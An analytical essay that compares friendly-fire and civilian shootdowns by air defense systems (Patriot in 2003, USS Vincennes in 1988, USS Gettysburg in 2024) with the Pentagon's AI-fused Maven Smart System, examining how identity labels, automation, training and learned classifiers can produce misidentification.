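# Air defense misidentification cases as analogies for AI-fused targeting pictures

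## Air tracks, identity labels and AI-fused targeting pictures

Air defense crews find aircraft and missiles, work out whose they are and shoot down the hostile ones. They rarely see their targets. They watch a display on which computers have turned radar echoes into symbols, each labeled with an identity such as friend, hostile or missile. These labels are occasionally wrong. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had identified as an incoming missile, killing both men aboard. Other air defenders have shot down friendly aircraft and civilian airliners after similar mistakes.

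The United States military now labels possible targets on a far larger scale. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines reports from many sensors, databases and analysts into one display, called a fused picture. Machine-learning programs mark objects of interest on it. How much a few shootdowns can teach about software that builds a targeting picture for a whole force depends largely on how each system gets from a sensor's signal to a label, because mistakes enter during that process and someone might still catch them there.

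### From radar echo to track

A radar sends out pulses and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. Engineers call one such detection a plot. A single plot is weak evidence of an object, because random receiver noise sometimes crosses the detection threshold and produces a false plot. A program called a tracker therefore looks for plots that form a plausible path and combines them into a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, motion and assigned identity.

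For each track, the tracker predicts where the object should be at the next radar update. An object at position x with velocity v should be at x + vT after T seconds, so an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second should be a kilometer further on when the radar updates four seconds later. A simple tracker then takes the plot nearest the predicted position, if it is close enough, and moves the recorded position part of the way from the prediction toward the plot. If the plot is 100 meters from the prediction and the tracker moves halfway, the recorded position shifts by 50 meters. The tracker starts new tracks from plots that fit no existing track and drops tracks that go too long without new plots.

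The speed and heading on the display are estimates, and their errors carry over into any rule that uses them. The identity label is attached to the system's record of the aircraft, called a track, and only indirectly to the aircraft itself. When two aircraft cross or fly close together, the tracker can assign detections of one to the track of the other, and the label then ends up on the wrong aircraft even though nobody changed it.

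### How a track gets its identity label

An identity label is the category that a system or a person gives to a track or a site, such as friend, hostile, missile or military facility. It can indicate what kind of object something is or whose it is. The Army manual *FM 44-100-2* lists classification and identification as separate functions of the Patriot's single radar, alongside detection and tracking. In practice, deciding what an object is can also settle the question of whose it is. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so a crew that believes one is diving at its battery has little reason to wonder whose it is.

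The best evidence that an aircraft is friendly is its reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically through a transponder. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may have failed or carry the wrong code, or the equipment sending the question may be faulty. Airliners answer in civilian modes with a four-digit code and an altitude, but an enemy could copy those replies.

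American planners knew before the Iraq war that IFF needed attention. In November 2001 a council of senior officers told the services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF mode then in use. The resulting guidance, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), was approved three months before the invasion.

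When IFF does not identify a track, the system has to rely on behavior, comparing the track's speed, altitude and path with the profiles of known threats. Commanders also assign missile batteries zones that friendly aircraft must avoid, and give returning pilots corridors with set altitudes and speeds. A track that keeps to a corridor looks friendly, so a friendly pilot who strays from it, perhaps because the aircraft is damaged, starts to look like an intruder.

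The operator can weigh all this and accept or change the label. Patriot's software offers six identities: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The scale is crude, but it at least lets a crew tell an assumed friend from a true one.

The label also affects how much human judgment follows. Kelsey Atherton's *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings, describes the Army's later rules for Patriot. Crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the computer still detects and tracks targets but a person decides whether to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically choose automatic. The Army adopted the manual-only rule to reduce fratricide, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. But the rule protects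 a friendly jet only if the computer classes it as an aircraft, because a jet mislabeled as a ballistic or anti-radiation missile can be engaged in the faster automatic mode.

Data links carry tracks between units, so a crew can use data from other units' sensors. Link 16, a radio network used by NATO members, assigns each participant time slots for transmission. Aircraft, ships and ground units can use it to exchange their pictures in near real time, along with text, images and voice. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked this help because its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, and it reached its headquarters by radio through another battery. British investigators found that the crew therefore lacked the widest available picture of the airspace. But a link transmits wrong labels as quickly as correct ones, and the receiving crew sees only a symbol,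 without the radar echoes used to produce it.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to find and follow objects in the footage. Google joined early and withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the program from the platform. "Maven" covers the whole effort, including computer-vision models that recognize targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform that combines the output of those models with many other feeds and shows the result on a shared map.

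In 2024 the Maven installation at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, ground-based and imaging radar, intercepted signals and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics and supply chain status. Before Maven, analysts gathered such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

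Computer-vision models search live video from drones and satellites for objects that resemble their training examples, label them, and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts then review and validate the labels. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward and says the platform speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigor, but it gives no error rates to support the claim about rigor. Validation may be quick because the interface is good or because analysts check the labels only lightly.

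Language models take these detections as input. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Palantir's documentation describes one tool for analyzing documents that users upload, another that gives assistants access to a command's own data, and a third for building functions around a language model without writing code. In a Palantir example from March 2026, one of these assistants receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. An error in the original detection would carry over into the recommendation, which is written in fluent prose and is one step further from the image.

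Anthropic's model Claude filled this role on the classified networks into 2026. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over permitted uses, and a federal judge has since permanently blocked the label (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*). The Pentagon has meanwhile signed agreements with other developers, so the language model behind the map may change while the map looks the same.

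Stanley demonstrated the path from detection to attack in March 2026. With a few mouse clicks, the user turns an object on the map into a detection, which enters a workflow. The software proposes courses of action and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches its effects through the same interface. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a former senior defense official who thought the video left out much of what the platform does and misled viewers into thinking AI was running the war with Iran.

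Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That statement doesn't specify how much they examine before deciding. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after talks with company representatives in May 2026 that parts of the software allow a high degree of automation. A person approves the target, and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. The former official interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) saw a fundamental difference between a platform that shows people a picture, or proposes targets for them to review, and one they use to do the targeting itself. Maven could in theory become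 the second kind.

Most of the public evidence about Maven's performance concerns speed. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In earlier exercises, an Army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). None of these figures measures the share of labels that were correct, or how many of the 13,000 targets began as machine detections and how many came from older lists that the platform only displayed.

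The number of Maven Smart System users grew from a little over 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and had passed 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official said at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. On October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon of the commands its order covers. In November the Coast Guard added Maven to its modernization plan, as Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Training was still catching up early in 2026, when Army instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

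All the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function, now use Maven, as do some NATO allies. Its use has spread beyond targeting to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with a lasting line in the defense budget, by the end of September. In August a Pentagon official said only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Public reporting does not establish whether the department met the deadline.

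### When a lesson carries over

Several writers have already applied the lesson of the Patriot cases to AI. Atherton used the Tornado case to argue that automation changes the kinds of error made in war, and pointed to the shortage of realistic training data. Branko Ruzic's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) applied the case to sensor fusion, arguing that the 2003 fault was confined to one battery, whereas a faulty model would repeat its error wherever it runs. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) made the connection to AI days after Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, before investigators had established whether software was to blame.

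Two accidents that resemble each other are worth comparing closely, but the resemblance can mislead. A lesson from air defense applies to a fused targeting picture if the same mechanism is present, the conditions that made it dangerous still hold, and nothing new blocks that mechanism.

A missing IFF reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. This rule does not apply literally to buildings, which are among Maven's targets, because they have no transponders. But a broader version is relevant, because analysts can also treat the absence of a protective mark, such as a hospital's entry in a database, as evidence of military use. Whether that is dangerous depends on how complete the database is and whether anyone checks the site by other means before an attack.

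In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Navy F/A-18, the second fatal friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot that year. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses found that the operator accepted the system's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information he had. A person at a Maven workstation could clearly make the same error by approving a machine's label without testing it. But the Patriot operator believed a missile was on its way, while a planner looking at a fixed site may have hours or days to decide. The planner could use the extra time to test the label, which could prevent the error, or to process more targets.

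The differences between the two settings need testing. Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot used to sort objects in 2003, whereas Maven's vision models are learned classifiers, which assign labels using patterns fitted to training data. The two systems may fail on different objects and for different reasons, so it is not safe to assume that the mechanism is the same. The number of users also matters, because a label on a shared map can reach other software and people who know nothing about where it came from.

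Slower planning is the most likely safeguard against misidentification. The standard American cycle for planning daily air sorties takes 72 hours, which leaves time for checks that no Patriot crew had. But CSET argues that AI tools give the military a chance to revisit that timeline, so this protection may shrink as the tools spread.

The remaining difference is enemy deception, on which the Patriot cases of 2003 offer little guidance. British investigators attributed the Tornado's loss to how Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the automatic operation of the batteries and a missing IFF signal, not to Iraqi deception. An opponent who knows that software searches for certain shapes and signals has a strong incentive to supply false ones.

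## How air defenders came to fire on friendly and civilian aircraft

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The coalition sent Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, although their rules let them fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and stopped at least eight. Over the same period, Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

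The first aircraft was the British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track now met every condition for firing in self-defense, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after it had begun its descent.

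The computer had compared the jet's flight with a stored profile of anti-radiation missiles. The profile covered the many types available worldwide, so it was broad enough to match a jet descending to land. The British board thought it should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. If the crew had held fire, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

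IFF failed on both the Tornado and the battery. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado did not answer them. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start and found it working, yet investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. They suspected a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen could not follow the procedure for flying without IFF because they did not know they had lost it. The battery had also never loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters.

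Almost none of the evidence that the aircraft was friendly reached the people deciding whether to fire. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to base. Without its communications suite, the battery lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly jet with broken IFF. The planners who wrote the return procedure could have routed aircraft away from the Patriots, but they had not accounted for the batteries' positions and fields of fire.

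U.S. Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board, however, counted the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. It agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, so it faulted the rules as too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

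Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot got a cockpit warning that a radar was targeting him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Nobody was hurt. This time the pilot made the identification error, working from a warning that didn't show whose radar it was. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, near Karbala on April 2. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

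Central Command gave one of the two accounts of how that happened 20 months later, in a summary covered by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected the jet, mistook it for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's position. The matching reports made both batteries and the command center more confident, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

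The second account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's study of the shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On April 2 radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer supervising the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it, so the first launcher to become ready engaged the track. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found none and homed in on White's jet.

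The accounts disagree about the central error. In Central Command's account, people misidentified a real aircraft and decided to shoot at it. In Hawley's, the computer displayed a missile that did not exist, and a precaution adopted after the first accident turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The Center for Naval Analyses later found that the operator accepted a recommendation to fire without examining it, which fits Central Command's account better. Ding writes that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could generate false ballistic missile tracks, which could partly reconcile the two accounts. If that happened near Karbala, the operators saw a false missile that their own radars had produced while tracking a real jet.

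The investigators also disagreed about what the crew could have known. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch and recommended reprimanding the supervising officer. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone. There had been some warning before that night. In an account included in the AI Incident Database, a television reporter embedded with a battery said that operators had been seeing spurious missile tracks and wondering whether they were real.

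The Defense Science Board looked beyond the individual crews and found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly," as it had in many earlier exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support for a lasting fix. The air defense systems were also less connected than people assumed. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links to exchange data routinely and match each other's tracks, so a battery could be left to work largely on its own. The Army also ran Patriot in a largely automatic way that suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. The nine Iraqi missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, the radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown.

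The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Air Force had already responded to White's death by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in the campaign, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley points out that if it had, the batteries could hardly have stopped them, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to request permission.

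### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Airliners don't send encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, so the cruiser's crew could identify the plane only by its civilian transponder code and its behavior.

The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters that morning to investigate reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that automated tasks such as classifying targets and matching weapons to them. The ship's operators identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them, although Aegis had recorded it climbing. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

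According to Ding, the Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, established that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The crew's mistaken report that the airliner was descending must therefore have arisen after Aegis recorded its altitude. One explanation is that the airliner's track number had been reassigned to another plane. The Vincennes had given the airliner the number 4474, while USS Sides, a ship operating with it, had entered the same aircraft as 4131. In a reconstruction by Navy captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept 4131. It then assigned 4474 to an American Navy plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data for the Navy plane, which was descending.

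Ding treats the reassignment as possible but unproven. The crew may instead have read the aircraft's shrinking distance from the ship as its altitude. The display made either mistake harder to catch because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times and do the arithmetic in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator while the ship was fighting surface boats.

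A misattributed IFF reply added to the error. An operator saw a military code that the crew connected with Iranian F-14s and attributed it to the approaching airliner, which was sending a civilian code. The Navy's investigators concluded that he had probably left his equipment's range setting on Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield from which the airliner had taken off, and had picked up a military aircraft there.

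Stress and expectation may explain why the crew did not correct the errors for four minutes. Navy and congressional investigators used the term "scenario fulfillment" for a crew's unconscious tendency to reinterpret evidence that conflicts with the attack it expects. Ding writes that later examiners put more weight on overloaded operators and awkward displays. These explanations are compatible, because an operator who expects an attack is less likely to recheck a calculation that seems to confirm one.

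### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was in charge of air defense for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships. It had operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and its crew had taken no part in planning the strikes that the carrier's jets flew against the Houthis on December 21.

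The ship's picture of friendly aircraft got worse that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes a three-hour loss of Link 16, the data link that should have shown the jets' positions. The Houthis answered the American strikes sooner than expected, and the air wing surprised the Gettysburg's captain by switching some strike jets to defending the ships. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labeled two returning F/A-18s "unknown."

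IFF should have corrected that, but it had been failing for weeks. The display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes left out replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to one account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch in the combat information center, where the crew tracks and engages targets, changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF was faulty. They therefore did not know that a missing reply meant little that night.

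The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, restoring it only shortly before the engagement, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The cruiser's crew then mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first jet's pilot and weapons officer saw a missile curve toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew lit the afterburners and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The motor of the missile chasing them burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

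A legal officer on the strike group's staff was the first to notice something wrong, when the supposed missile appeared as a friendly track. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have halted the firing, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Only an immediate order could have protected the second jet, because the two launches came within about a minute of each other, but the delay left the third jet at risk for several minutes after people had begun to suspect that the targets were friendly.

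The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident," as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. According to Eyer, one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the radar reduction, and someone else labeled it a missile when the radar found it again. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. A woman on the carrier also announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, he wrote, but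 not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are unconfirmed, but they would explain the Navy's conclusion. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence that it had misidentified the plane. On the Gettysburg, if Eyer is right, several people identified the aircraft correctly but could not tell the captain in time.

The Navy's public account emphasized human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge one another, and poor cohesion across the group. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," though they added that people at several levels could have prevented it. Naval officers told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the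 fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

### Losses during the 2026 war with Iran

Too little is known yet about two recent incidents to reconstruct them in this way. Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, but early suggestions that software played a part were speculation. On December 4 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to a preliminary Central Command assessment quoted by Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. An unnamed official said that American forces had fired on the jet, according to Toropin (2026), in *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*. As of December 6, it was still unclear whether anything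 had hit the jet, and a full investigation was under way. Since the error came from another aircraft, the case may have little to do with how ground or ship crews label tracks.

### Automation, training and acquisition

The completed investigations describe quite different combinations of human and machine error.

| Aircraft | Wrong label | Evidence against it | Who had the evidence | Time to decide |
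|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Normal return to base; wider air picture | Other units and planners | About one minute |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Disputed | Disputed | Very short; reports seconds apart |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Iranian F-14 | Recorded climb; civilian IFF code | The ship's own system | About four minutes |
| F/A-18s near Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Several signs that they were friendly | People on the cruiser and elsewhere in the group | Enough, according to the investigators |

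Writers who use these cases to warn about automation usually have Patriot in mind, where the computer supplied a wrong label and people accepted it. The Vincennes case was nearly the reverse, because Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb but the crew announced a descent. Unless the reassigned track number misled them, those operators would have done better to rely more on their computer. On the Gettysburg, the system did not show friendly identifications or showed them late, and the crew assumed it was seeing what it expected, a Houthi missile. Telling operators to distrust the machine would have helped the Patriot operators in Kuwait but could have made things worse on the Vincennes.

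Hawley gives the fullest argument that automation was at fault in the Patriot cases. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to meet the first wave of a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where false alarms were a tolerable risk and there were few friendly aircraft. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Its algorithms were "brittle," meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised operators to leave that mode off against ordinary air threats.

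During the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left too little time for manual engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was pleased with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automated air defense, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. In 2004 an Army general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's answer is that they mostly can't, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds.

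Hawley therefore thinks the human in the loop was a weak safeguard from the start, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He considers automation necessary against a large missile attack, but he wants crews who have learned from difficult practice cases when to doubt the system. After 2003, the Army added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened the training much, and that crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

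This overlaps with the second explanation, which blames training and organization. Some researchers hold that certain organizations keep dangerous technology safe through experience, constant wariness and a readiness to let junior specialists challenge their superiors. The Navy's findings suggest that the Gettysburg lacked those habits. Hawley thought that Patriot units also fell short of this standard, and named carrier flight decks among the places that met it. The Truman's deployment is a reason to treat such lists with caution. Months after the Gettysburg shot down one of the Truman's jets, the carrier lost another when an arresting wire failed, and investigators blamed poor maintenance and training as well as a faulty part.

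Ding looks for earlier causes in how the military buys software. Contractors usually worked from a fixed list of requirements and then designed, built and tested the system in sequence, a method known as the waterfall model. Operators tried the system near the end, when changes were expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the mid-1970s he urged his bosses to show on the display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the display on the Vincennes lacked the feature. He remembered the Navy's review of the software requirements as a single meeting of a few hours.

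Testing did not make up for this. Government auditors, who had finished their interviews before the Vincennes fired, found that Aegis crews in tests could often deduce when a threat would appear and roughly where it would come from. Ding writes that operational testing of the Patriot had revealed the danger of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. In 1991 engineers already had a fix for a Patriot timing error, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A Scud missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers.

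Ding's strongest evidence is that people knew about several of these hazards before anyone died. An accident that nobody could have foreseen would support the rival theory of "normal accidents," which holds that complex, fast-moving systems will inevitably fail through unexpected combinations of events. Ding concedes that the false tracks behind the F/A-18 loss fit that theory fairly well. His evidence that a different approach prevents accidents is thinner. It comes from flight-planning software that an Air Force team repaired with its users' help during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That operation lasted 17 days, and the software did not have to identify targets.

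The Gettysburg was not among Ding's cases, so it offers a partial test of his theory. Station HYPO published Eyer's claim that the Navy had delivered the ship's software with serious faults and had not told the crew about them, including one known since 2021 that delayed electronic warfare messages. If correct, this closely matches Ding's argument. The fleet-wide IFF problem also supports his argument, but software alone cannot explain the shootdown. More than 30 American warships had been in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the Navy's investigation describes only one shootdown of a friendly jet, by the Gettysburg. A known fault probably led to the loss of an aircraft in this case because the crew was unfamiliar with the ship's group and the watchstanders were uninformed.

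That combination is more persuasive than any of the explanations alone. Decisions made years earlier left operators with displays that hid what they needed or labels that were too broad. Training and organization then determined whether they noticed, and the short time available limited how they could respond. The importance of each factor varies by case. Better teamwork might well have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down, but it would have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it had one minute, no transponder signal from the aircraft and no access to the wider air picture.

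### Mechanisms without rates

All of this evidence comes from cases in which someone fired a missile. After a shootdown, a board investigates the causes. When a crew mislabels a friendly aircraft and someone corrects the label, there is usually no board and often no public record. The public learned that the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet only because the cruiser had destroyed the first.

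The invasion of Iraq is one of the few cases with enough data to calculate a rate of friendly fire, but the rate depends on what is counted. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements. Ding includes the F-16 incident and gets three out of 12, or 25 percent, although in that case the American pilot fired at the battery. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the two shootdowns come to about one for every 20,000 flights. Patriot looks dangerous by the first two figures but quite safe by the last. None of the figures includes aircraft that the system mislabeled but did not fire on, so they can't show how accurate its labels were.

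Conditions that investigators find before an accident may also be common on uneventful days. If the Gettysburg's identification systems really failed 11 times a day, nearly all of those failures passed without the ship firing at a friendly jet. The failures could still have been necessary for the one shootdown that followed, but estimating how much they raised the risk would require records from ordinary nights on this ship and others, which accident inquiries seldom collect.

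The people who run an inquiry also influence which causes it finds. Ding argues that military officers usually staff these boards and tend to avoid criticizing senior procurement officials. The 153-page Fogarty report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Ding chose his cases to test a theory about software, so software features in all of them.

One well-documented shootdown is still enough to prove that a silent transponder and an overly broad missile profile can cause a friendly crew's death. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that later happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley's own claim is more modest. He thinks specialists in his field are very good at predicting the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but very weak at predicting when those errors will occur or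 how many there will be.

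## Learned classifiers and what their confidence scores mean

British investigators could examine the missile profile that led Patriot to mislabel the Tornado, see that it was too broad and suggest a narrower one. Maven's vision models are learned classifiers and contain no such profile for an investigator to read. Learned classifiers usually give each label a score that looks like the probability that the label is right.

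### Written rules and fitted patterns

A simple written rule might label a track an anti-radiation missile if it flies faster than a certain speed, descends more steeply than a certain angle and heads almost directly for the battery. After an accident, an investigator can compare the aircraft's recorded flight with each threshold and work out which other aircraft would meet all of them. An engineer can then change a single threshold.

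Engineers build a learned classifier by collecting thousands of labeled images and running a program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often millions of them, to make its output match as many of the labels as possible. An investigator could read every number and still not know why the network labeled a truck as a missile launcher. Engineers usually correct such a mistake by adding examples and retraining the network, which can also change its answers on other images.

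Investigators can still learn what a network relies on by experimenting with it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a modern network on radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, a standard test set for more than 25 years. The network identified 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blacked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still identified 73 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground therefore differed between vehicle types in a way the network could use.

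A shortcut like this works only while the ground stays the same. On a newer set of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, the network was right 97 percent of the time in the places where it had trained and 23 percent of the time in new ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, its accuracy in the new places rose to 31 percent, so the surroundings had caused some of its errors.

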